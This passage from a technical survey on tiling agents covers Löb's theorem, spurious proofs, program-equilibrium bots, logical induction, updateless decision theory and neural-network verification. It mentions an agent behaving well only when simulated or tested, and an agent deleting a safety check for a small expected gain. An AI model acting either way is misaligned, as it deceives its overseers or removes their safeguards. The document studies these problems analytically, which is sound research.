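| Herreshoff's descending theories | A, if the proof uses the next theory in the sequence | Yes |
| Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism | A with κ lowered by one, if κ > 0 | No |
| Weaver's assertibility | "A is assertible", which permits the same actions | Apparently |
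| Fallenstein and Kumar's model polymorphism | A, if there is one more large cardinal | Their example concerns only safety |

An agent that uses T<sub>5</sub> can accept reports from an assistant that uses T<sub>6</sub>, however long the proof, and can draw general conclusions from them. It doesn't trust T<sub>5</sub> in this way, so it can't act on a short proof that it could itself prove A. Fallenstein's agent can accept a report from an equal if the report is about safety over κ steps, but it loses one step by doing so. If the assistant reports a theorem that doesn't mention κ, such as a fact about prime numbers, the agent learns only that the theorem is true if κ > 0, and it can't prove that κ > 0. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system has a similar limit, because it has to assume one more cardinal each time it takes a proof on trust.

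Weaver's machine is the only one that can act in all four situations without weakening its system or the claim. It can do this because its designer told it to treat "A is assertible" as good enough, even though its system can't prove that assertible sentences are true. For an assistant that only proves theorems, this is a simple and sensible solution. For a long line of successors that act on their own, Fallenstein's approach looks better, because it stops them from passing a task along forever and we can prove from outside that its theory is sound.

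*Vingean reflection* observes that the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox both now have solutions, but that people are still dissatisfied and have not explained very well what more they want. One complaint it lists is about naturalistic trust. An agent that meets another agent with exactly its own axioms, and knows that the other reasons correctly from them, still can't accept a theorem just because the other agent asserts it.

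## What happens when proof-based agents reason about themselves and each other?

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving that whatever an identical successor proves is true. The theorem can also lead an agent to prove something absurd about its own choice and then act on that proof.

### Taking the $5

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all it wants is money. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe, the agent knows its own program and the program of its world, which simply pays whatever the agent takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form:

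if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Surprisingly, such a proof can exist. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". In logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so the agent can reason as follows.

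1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then my search will find a proof, and I will take the $5.
3. The world will pay me $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. I won't take the $10, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true too.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that proves line 5 also proves P. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, but P is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Further thought won't correct the mistake, because the agent never sees what taking the $10 would have paid.

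*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the example to an agent that harms itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. By Löb's theorem, the agent harms itself, even though a proof that it will do so is not a good reason to do it.

With a proof checker, a hostile suggester could at worst keep the agent with two registers from acting. Vladimir Slepnev showed that an agent that compares actions lacks this protection. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory, the theory of choice he was modelling), the agent gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A hostile program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that every other action yields at most 5. Löb's theorem implies that a valid proof exists, so the agent's checker accepts it, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

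### What the repairs leave unsolved

An agent could look for any proof about what its actions yield, starting with the shortest. It would then take the $10, because the proof that the $10 pays $10 is very short. But if the world runs a long calculation before paying out the $10, that proof has to follow the calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it and stay about the same length. The agent may then find the spurious proof first, even if no hostile program is involved.

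The agent with two registers avoids the problem because it never compares actions. Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that the agent needs a proof only about the action it takes. Suppose its goal is to get at least $7. To take the $5, it would have to prove "if I take the $5, I get at least $7". Taking the $5 would make this statement false, and sound axioms don't prove false statements.

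An agent with a fixed goal may settle for a poor action, though, and the problem returns if it tries to do better. Fallenstein considers an agent that takes a fallback action unless it can prove that another action is better. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that the fallback yields $1 and take the $5 instead. The same structure appears in a machine that keeps its present code unless it proves that a change would improve it.

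Slepnev proposed a repair called playing chicken. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. This blocks the spurious proof. The world's program pays $10 for taking the $10, so a proof of P could quickly be extended to a proof that the agent won't take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. So P has no proof, at least none short enough for the agent to find before it chooses. A drawback is that if a disastrous action is on the agent's list, nobody can give a short proof from the agent's own axioms that it will avoid that action, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking the action.

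Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. If an agent is certain it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent is slightly uncertain, the probability is defined but may still not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things. If the agent goes left only for this reason, it is making a mistake.

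The agent could instead try every action occasionally, at random, and learn what happens. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares this to playing chicken. Random exploration works in many cases, but an action taken at random can have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might benefit from an occasional random theft, because the interviewer can't predict it, but it wouldn't get the job if its policy were to steal.

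### Two programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points that one player earns.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the opponent does, so players who choose independently both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

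Now suppose each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before it chooses. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative example is a program, often called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit CliqueBot, a player who switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1 point. But adding a comment to one copy makes both programs defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

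*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev was the first to prove. One might expect both proof searches to fail, because each program seems to need the other to move first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

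1. If A is provable, then B is true, because FairBot 2 cooperates when it finds a proof of A.
2. If B is provable, then A is true, for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.

PA can prove line 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument depends only on what each program does when it finds a proof, so the programs can differ in wording or programming language. They can even use different axioms, provided that both sets include a common system strong enough for the argument. Two FairBots would still cooperate if one used the axiom that PA is consistent and the other used the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

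Löb's theorem leads to cooperation here only because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines CupodBot, which defects if it proves that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with the actions swapped, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot.

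When FairBot plays CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This outcome was an open question until Duclaux and colleagues proved it for a proof system whose axioms treat the two actions alike. In such a system, exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same exchange turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

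### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everybody, so it gets 3 points when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a fault. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and make its host much sicker but doesn't, and say nobody would reward the virus by deliberately infecting friends.

Their PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these conditions hold.

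- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA, with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test involving DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, and so does another PrudentBot. The extra axiom is necessary because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and if PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates.

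PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program can't do this if it decides purely on what is provable about how its opponent treats it. If such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as CooperateBot does. The program can't tell the two apart without considering how they treat other programs.

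No program does best against every opponent, since for any program somebody could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. PrudentBot would also do badly against an opponent that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues don't expect such opponents to arise naturally, but they have no formal argument for ignoring them.

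### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined above is not a real program, because no program can always determine whether a proof exists. Critch therefore studied a version that searches only for proofs of up to k characters. This required a new form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Critch's bounded theorem is that if PA proves

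for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)

then there is some threshold above which PA proves p(k) for every k.

The theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than the length PA needs to verify a proof of about log k characters. The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log k digits. Critch expects the length needed to verify a proof to be roughly proportional to the proof's own length in a well-designed system, so f(k) only has to outgrow log k. The system must also write numbers compactly and allow abbreviations. For two FairBots, p(k) is "they cooperate" and f(k) is k, which easily meets the condition (if k is a million, log k is about 20).

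So two FairBots cooperate once k is large enough, although the theorem doesn't give the threshold. Critch extends the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will, as long as both allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer.

The search is finite but can still take too long to finish in practice. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10<sup>170</sup> texts of 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues established how their programs behave by proving theorems about them in Lean, not by running them. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines.

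Limits on proof length cause more trouble for PrudentBot. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that a search through all proofs of up to k characters fails, which requires ruling out any proof of a contradiction of about that length. Duclaux and colleagues call it an open question whether this can itself be proved in about k characters, so they can state the outcomes of some pairings only conditionally.

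### Running the opponent instead

A program could also run its opponent and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever stops. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent with itself as the other player and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

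When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. The chain is ten programs long on average if ε is 0.1, and longer if ε is smaller.

The drawback of this simplicity is that the program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and gets no points when it does. DefectBot gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating would have given it 3 points, so it gains nothing by defecting as long as ε is at most 2/3. With ε at 0.1, DefectBot averages 1.3 points.

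The programs score as follows, assuming that those which use proofs can search for long enough.

| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a rewritten copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and its ε-grounded version also cooperate with each other. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action, so it cooperates if FairBot does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded program, because that program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot has to accept opponents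 that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is no more than 1 − ε.

FairBot's guarantee against exploitation depends on sound axioms, and it can cooperate only if it can prove things about its opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. The ε-grounded program is more practical because it only has to run its opponent, but it doesn't work for every game. It also assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could tell the difference might cooperate only when simulated, much as an AI system might behave well only in tests.

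Both approaches require an accurate copy of the opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues name this as one reason their theorems don't yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate. Some recent experiments provide such copies. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs that could read each other's code, and a population of models converged to approximate program equilibria.

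### When acting on a proof makes its hypothesis false

A proof checker would accept both the FairBots' proof and the proof that leads an agent to take the $5. The FairBots' theorem describes what both programs will do, and they then do it. The other theorem includes the hypothesis "if I take the $10", which the agent makes false by acting on the proof. That theorem is still true, but it is useless for deciding whether to take the $10.

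An agent can safely act on some statements about its own choices. Oesterheld discusses a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it finds a proof, it cooperates, so the hypothesis is true and the opponent must cooperate too. The danger arises when an agent rejects an action because of a theorem about its consequences.

People can make a related mistake. The valve engineer can prove from the description of her controller that if both valves are ever open together, the tank will be safe, simply because that controller never opens both. If she removes the controller's check on the other valve because of this theorem, the description is no longer true, and the liquids can mix.

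## Can an agent trust reasoning that is only probable?

A proof-based agent won't build a successor unless it is certain that the successor's actions will be good. That certainty is impossible with real machines, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the successor's memory and make it act without first proving that the action is good. If the chance of this is one in a trillion, it seems absurd to refuse to build the successor over it. An agent that reasoned with probabilities could allow for the error and trust the successor almost as much as if the error were impossible.

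Probabilistic reasoning might also avoid the Löbian obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Part of the reason is that the theorem's proof relies on the fact that if C and "if C then D" are both provable, so is D. If C and "if C then D" are each 95% probable, D may be only 90% probable, so "at least 95% probable" can't replace "provable" in the proof.

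This only removes a reason to think trust is impossible. To have grounds for trust, the parent must reason about the probabilities its successor will assign. If the successor has the same design, the parent is in effect reasoning about its own probabilities.

### "You assign me a probability below 30%"

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If one could, it would contain a sentence that is true exactly when it isn't true. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz asked whether a language could describe the probabilities of its own sentences instead. Steinhardt thought MIRI had oversold the paper's result.

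Suppose a system assigns a probability P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences that mention P. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains that these probabilities must be coherent, meaning that logical truths have probability 1, contradictions have probability 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ).

The system can't know its own probabilities exactly, although we would like it to. Let W be the sentence "the system assigns W a probability below 30%". If the system knew that its probability for W was below 30%, it would be certain that W is true, so its probability would be 100%. If it knew that its probability was 30% or more, it would be certain that W is false, so its probability would be 0.

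Christiano and his co-authors therefore ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

In the second half, the P inside the brackets is the system's own symbol for its probabilities. The system can determine each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not necessarily exactly. This leaves one possible probability for W.

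- If P(W) were 29%, the system would be certain that P(W) is below 30%. That is what W states, so P(W) would be 100%.
- If P(W) were 31%, the system would be certain that P(W) is above 30%, so P(W) would be 0.
- If P(W) is exactly 30%, the system is certain that P(W) lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and in every narrower interval around 30%. It can't tell whether P(W) is slightly below 30%. It gives that possibility a probability of 30%, which is the value we started with.

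An outsider can see that W is false, since its probability is 30% and not less. The system can't see this.

### What the existence proof leaves open

The proof that such a system is possible starts with any coherent assignment of probabilities and lists all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b" about it. It then collects every coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to everything on the list. An assignment obeys the reflection principle if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment does.

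MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented this as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But the proof doesn't give a way to compute the probabilities, and nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use them to approve a successor.

The system's consistency also requires some odd beliefs. For every whole number n, the system is certain that P(W) differs from 30% by less than 1/n. If it concluded that this holds for all n at once, it would know that P(W) is exactly 30%, and the contradiction would return. So it has to be certain of every instance of a general claim without being certain of the claim itself. This violates Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability that all numbers have some property to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers have it. A system that violates the condition might be certain, for each second,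 that two valves won't be open together then, and still doubt that they will never be open together.

No computable method can avoid this problem completely. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that a probability definable in arithmetic can't satisfy Gaifman's condition if "all numbers" means the ordinary natural numbers. A definable probability that satisfied the condition would be 1 for every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 for every false one, so "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. Any probabilities that a program converges on are definable in arithmetic, so the result covers them too.

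The system also cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. If it were, it could repeat our argument about 29% and 31%, conclude that P(W) is exactly 30%, and infer that W is false. *Existence of distributions that are expectation reflective and know it* describes a weaker principle that does allow this certainty. The system's estimates of its own probabilities may be too high or too low, provided that the errors balance out on average. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* returns to the problem of computation and looks for a distribution that is definable in the language and knows facts about the probabilities given by its definition. "Limit-computable" means that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right values, although it may never be able to determine how close they are.

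Other researchers have changed what it means to assign a probability. *How to express self-referential probability* gives some troublesome sentences a range of probabilities instead of a single value. This avoids contradictions, but the range may be as wide as 0 to 1, and a parent could do little with the information that its successor's confidence in something is between 0% and 100%. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about whether a program will produce a given output with more than a given probability. It may answer at random when the two probabilities are equal. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) uses such oracles for players in a game who must predict opponents who are predicting them. All the players can then give some positive probability to the strategies that the others use.

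### Prices that efficient traders can't beat

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be certain of the digit without calculating it.

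Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents. A slow process gradually settles these bets by proving theorems. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of "efficient") can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

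For example, suppose the inductor kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for larger and larger n. As far as anyone knows, about a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader could keep selling these shares, staking a small part of its money each time, and would gain about 10 cents a share on average, so its total profit would grow without limit. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits, in which case the inductor learns to predict them too.

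The algorithm combines more and more of the possible traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. Each day it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Unlike the probabilities in the 2013 existence proof, these prices are computable.

Traders can also bet on statements about the prices themselves, including a version of W, "today's price for this statement is below 30 cents". Its price approaches 30 cents. This works because a trader's orders have to change smoothly with the price. A trader can't buy many shares at 29.999 cents and sell them all at 30.001, so it can't exploit the exact price at which the statement changes from true to false.

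The property that matters most for tiling is self-trust. Let P<sub>n</sub>(φ) be the price of φ on day n, and let m be some later day. Then, roughly,

P<sub>n</sub>(φ, given that P<sub>m</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor learned that it would later be more than 95% sure of φ, it would now be at least about 95% sure. The condition on the later price has to be slightly blurred, so that it takes effect gradually as the price rises past p. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes this as access to future beliefs with limited precision.

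The parent can have the principle "if my later self is 95% sure of A, then A is about 95% likely", which is close to the one it wanted but couldn't have, "if my successor proves A, then A is true".

### Why the limit says little about Tuesday

Self-trust and most of the inductor's other good properties hold in the limit, which is compatible with any finite number of errors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if one changes an inductor's prices arbitrarily on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. One could therefore set its price for "this rewrite is safe" to 99 cents on each of the first million days, whether or not the rewrite is safe. A trader who won ten cents a day from this would make $100,000, which the definition of a logical inductor allows because the profit is finite.

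Testing gave the engineer a definite bound of 3/n after n successful trials, subject to assumptions about the trials. The inductor gives no such figure to an agent that has to decide by a certain date whether to replace its safety module. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and wastes resources, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The inductor also isn't an agent, because it doesn't choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about.

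### Two attempts from 2018

In two LessWrong posts from 2018, a writer called Diffractor tried to build tiling agents with these tools. The June post presents a colleague's result about an agent that chooses 0 or 1 every day. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how good its whole future will be after each choice, and picks the choice with the higher estimate. In the limit, it has nothing to gain by handing its next few choices to another program.

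However, the agent must be able to efficiently work out the other program's choices in advance. The program can't respond to the environment or to the inductor's prices in ways the agent can't simulate. This excludes every successor cleverer than the agent, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

The proof also assumes that the agent would still judge its own choices correctly if it had behaved differently for the last few days. This is doubtful, because the agent gets no feedback about actions it doesn't take. The number of days must also be fixed. For ten days, the agent's estimates must become accurate for all 1,024 possible histories of choices. If the number of days grew over time, new histories could appear faster than the agent learned about the old ones. Diffractor compared the agent to someone on a beach who knows that a steady swimmer would reach a distant island, but doesn't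 set off because they don't quite trust themselves to keep swimming.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, from August, was more ambitious, setting out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would tile in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. The post warned that the proof might have serious problems and invited readers to look for them.

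Despite these difficulties, one commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's 2024 call for help with tiling, had lost interest in the proof-based Löbian approach because probabilistic results could be strong enough and the probabilistic solutions looked much less suspicious.

### When would an agent leave itself alone?

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proof. One agent trusts another if it wouldn't want to modify the other agent when given the chance. A design tiles if an agent with that design trusts its own later versions. The researchers offer their theorems as sketches to develop further.

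Ordinary expected-utility maximisers often fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After seeing heads, the agent would only lose $10 by paying, so it refuses. An agent that foresaw this would want to rewrite itself beforehand so that it would pay.

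Updateless decision theory (UDT) removes the conflict. A UDT agent always does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, judging by its initial probabilities. Of the two versions, UDT 1.0 calculates each response when it is needed, while UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in one calculation.

UDT 1.1 tiles almost trivially. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that acts as if it had done so, with the same outward behaviour, but skips the rewrite. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, a condition Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers the rewrite. But UDT 1.1 plans every response in advance, so it isn't trusting a successor to work anything out.

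UDT 1.0 leaves some reasoning to its later selves, but it can fail to coordinate with them. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, and won't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be green with probability q, pressing green is worth $10q on average and pressing red is worth $5(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is below a third. In that case, it would do better to rewrite itself to press green.

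Demski and colleagues prove one theorem by assuming that the agent never falls into such traps. They find this unsatisfying because the agent then trusts itself only by assumption. Their main theorem makes more detailed assumptions. Imagine an agent that acts on Monday and Tuesday, and could rewrite itself on Monday to force a particular action on Tuesday.

| Assumption | What it requires here |
|---|---|
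| Limited Self-Modification | A rewrite fixes only one other choice, and can't force a further rewrite |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewriting is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewrite and then taking the same action on Tuesday anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Leaving Tuesday to "whatever my calculation picks as Tuesday's part of the best plan" is worth at least as much as the best plan with both actions spelled out |
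| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the best action for Tuesday, considered alone, is also Tuesday's part of the best plan |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will do whatever its calculation ranks highest |

The proof compares the rewrite with the best thing the agent could do on Monday without rewriting.

1. By the two assumptions about rewrites, the rewrite is worth the same as a pretended rewrite followed by the same action on Tuesday.
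2. This is a plan for both days, so it is worth no more than the best such plan.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best plan is worth no more than taking some ordinary action on Monday and leaving Tuesday to the calculation for both days.
4. By Action Coordination, that calculation picks the same action for Tuesday as the calculation for Tuesday alone.
5. The agent already knows that it will follow the calculation for Tuesday alone, so assuming that it does changes nothing. The value in step 3 is therefore just the value of an ordinary action on Monday.

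So the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. It doesn't have to know what it will do later, which satisfies the Vingean principle.

The argument depends mostly on an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose that on Tuesday action X is worth 0.60 to the agent and action Y is worth 0.50. On Monday the agent could work this out, but when it thinks about its future calculation in the abstract, it considers X and Y equally likely to be chosen. It then values leaving the choice to Tuesday at 0.55, and would rather force X. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value its future choice at 0.60 or more before it knows what the choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

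The assumption also sets no upper limit on how highly an agent rates its future choices, so an agent that always overestimated them would satisfy it and leave itself unchanged for a bad reason. The theorem describes when an agent would keep its own design, which even an agent with a terrible goal might do.

Another difficulty is that the agent has to calculate what it expects its own expectations to be. The 2013 reflection principle allows this without contradiction, but nobody can feasibly compute the probabilities. Logical induction is computable, but it suits UDT badly. A UDT agent defers to the beliefs it started with, and an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. At any time the inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far too long to be among them. The inductor therefore gives the agent no probability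 of being in its own state of mind, and UDT needs that probability.

Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified inductor that solves this size problem. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier built a version of UDT on logical induction, but Demski and colleagues don't consider it a very good one, and it didn't lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for one.

### Trust with an error of ε

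*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to undervalue its future choice by up to ε, with utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The conclusion weakens by the same amount:

value of rewriting ≤ value of the best action without rewriting + ε

In the example with X and Y, ε is 0.05. The proof uses the assumption only once, and no later step multiplies the error. If the agent is also slightly unsure about Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, each of those uncertainties adds its own error to the total.

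This result is reassuring, but ε limits the gain the agent expects from rewriting itself, not the harm the rewrite would do. An agent that expects to gain 0.001 by deleting a safety check will still delete it. If the designers knew ε, they could in principle prevent this by penalising every rewrite by slightly more than ε. The penalty would also make the agent leave its code alone when it otherwise expected to do equally well either way.

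The paper shows that the error can shrink as the agent learns, though it doesn't give a value for ε. It uses a kind of agent that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer described in 2023. This agent keeps testing claims about how much reward an action will bring and rejects those that fail. Under further conditions, the average error over the first T rounds tends to zero as T grows, but the errors may never end. An agent that erred in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 errors in the first million rounds and a million in the first trillion, yet its average error would still tend to zero. Controlling the average is the wrong goal when a single bad rewrite can be permanent.

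Some of the further conditions are demanding. One version of the theorem requires the agent's choices in different situations to be independent of each other. Another drops this requirement, but the agent may then settle for a policy that isn't the best available. A third guarantees the best policy if the agent commits to trying every combination of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because it gets the same information by pretending to rewrite and taking the action the rewrite would force. But it still has to take that action, and if the action floods the plant, the agent may not get another round.

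All these results also assume that the agent and its rewritten version share one set of prices. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor. The parent would then have to judge estimates it didn't make and may not be able to reproduce, as it would with any successor smarter than itself.

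## What can be proved about trained neural networks?

A tiling agent has to prove something about a successor's program before approving it. Researchers can prove some things about neural networks, but far less than the agent would need to approve one as its successor.

The usual theorem has this form:

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y

where f is the function that the network computes. For a network that recognises road signs, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of a stop sign by at most one brightness level (out of 255) at each pixel. Y would contain every output that gives "stop sign" the highest score. The theorem covers an astronomical number of images, but a person could hardly tell them apart. It doesn't cover another photograph of the same sign.

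### Interval bounds by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, each between 0 and 1. Its hidden layer has two units. Each unit adds or subtracts the inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, an operation called ReLU. The output y is the difference between the two units:

h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)

h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

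y = h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>

Suppose we want to prove that y is never below −0.5. Interval bound propagation works out the possible range of each quantity, one layer at a time.

1. x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 2, so h<sub>1</sub> is too.
2. x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is between −1 and 1, so h<sub>2</sub> is between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

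These bounds are correct, but the lower one is too loose to prove the claim. For y to be −1, h<sub>1</sub> would have to be 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and h<sub>2</sub> would have to be 1, which requires x<sub>1</sub> to be 1. The method ignores that both units depend on the same inputs. In a deeper network, the bounds can get looser at each layer for the same reason.

One remedy is to split the region. If we halve the range of x<sub>1</sub> and repeat the calculation for each half, both calculations give a lower bound of −0.5, which proves the claim. A hundred slices would raise the bound to −0.01. But a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce about 10<sup>925</sup> pieces.

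Another remedy is to keep track of formulas as well as ranges. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2, so h<sub>2</sub> is at most (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2. Since h<sub>1</sub> is exactly x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> in this region,

y ≥ x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − (x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> + 1)/2 = 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub> − 0.5

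The right-hand side is never below −0.5, which proves the claim without any splitting.

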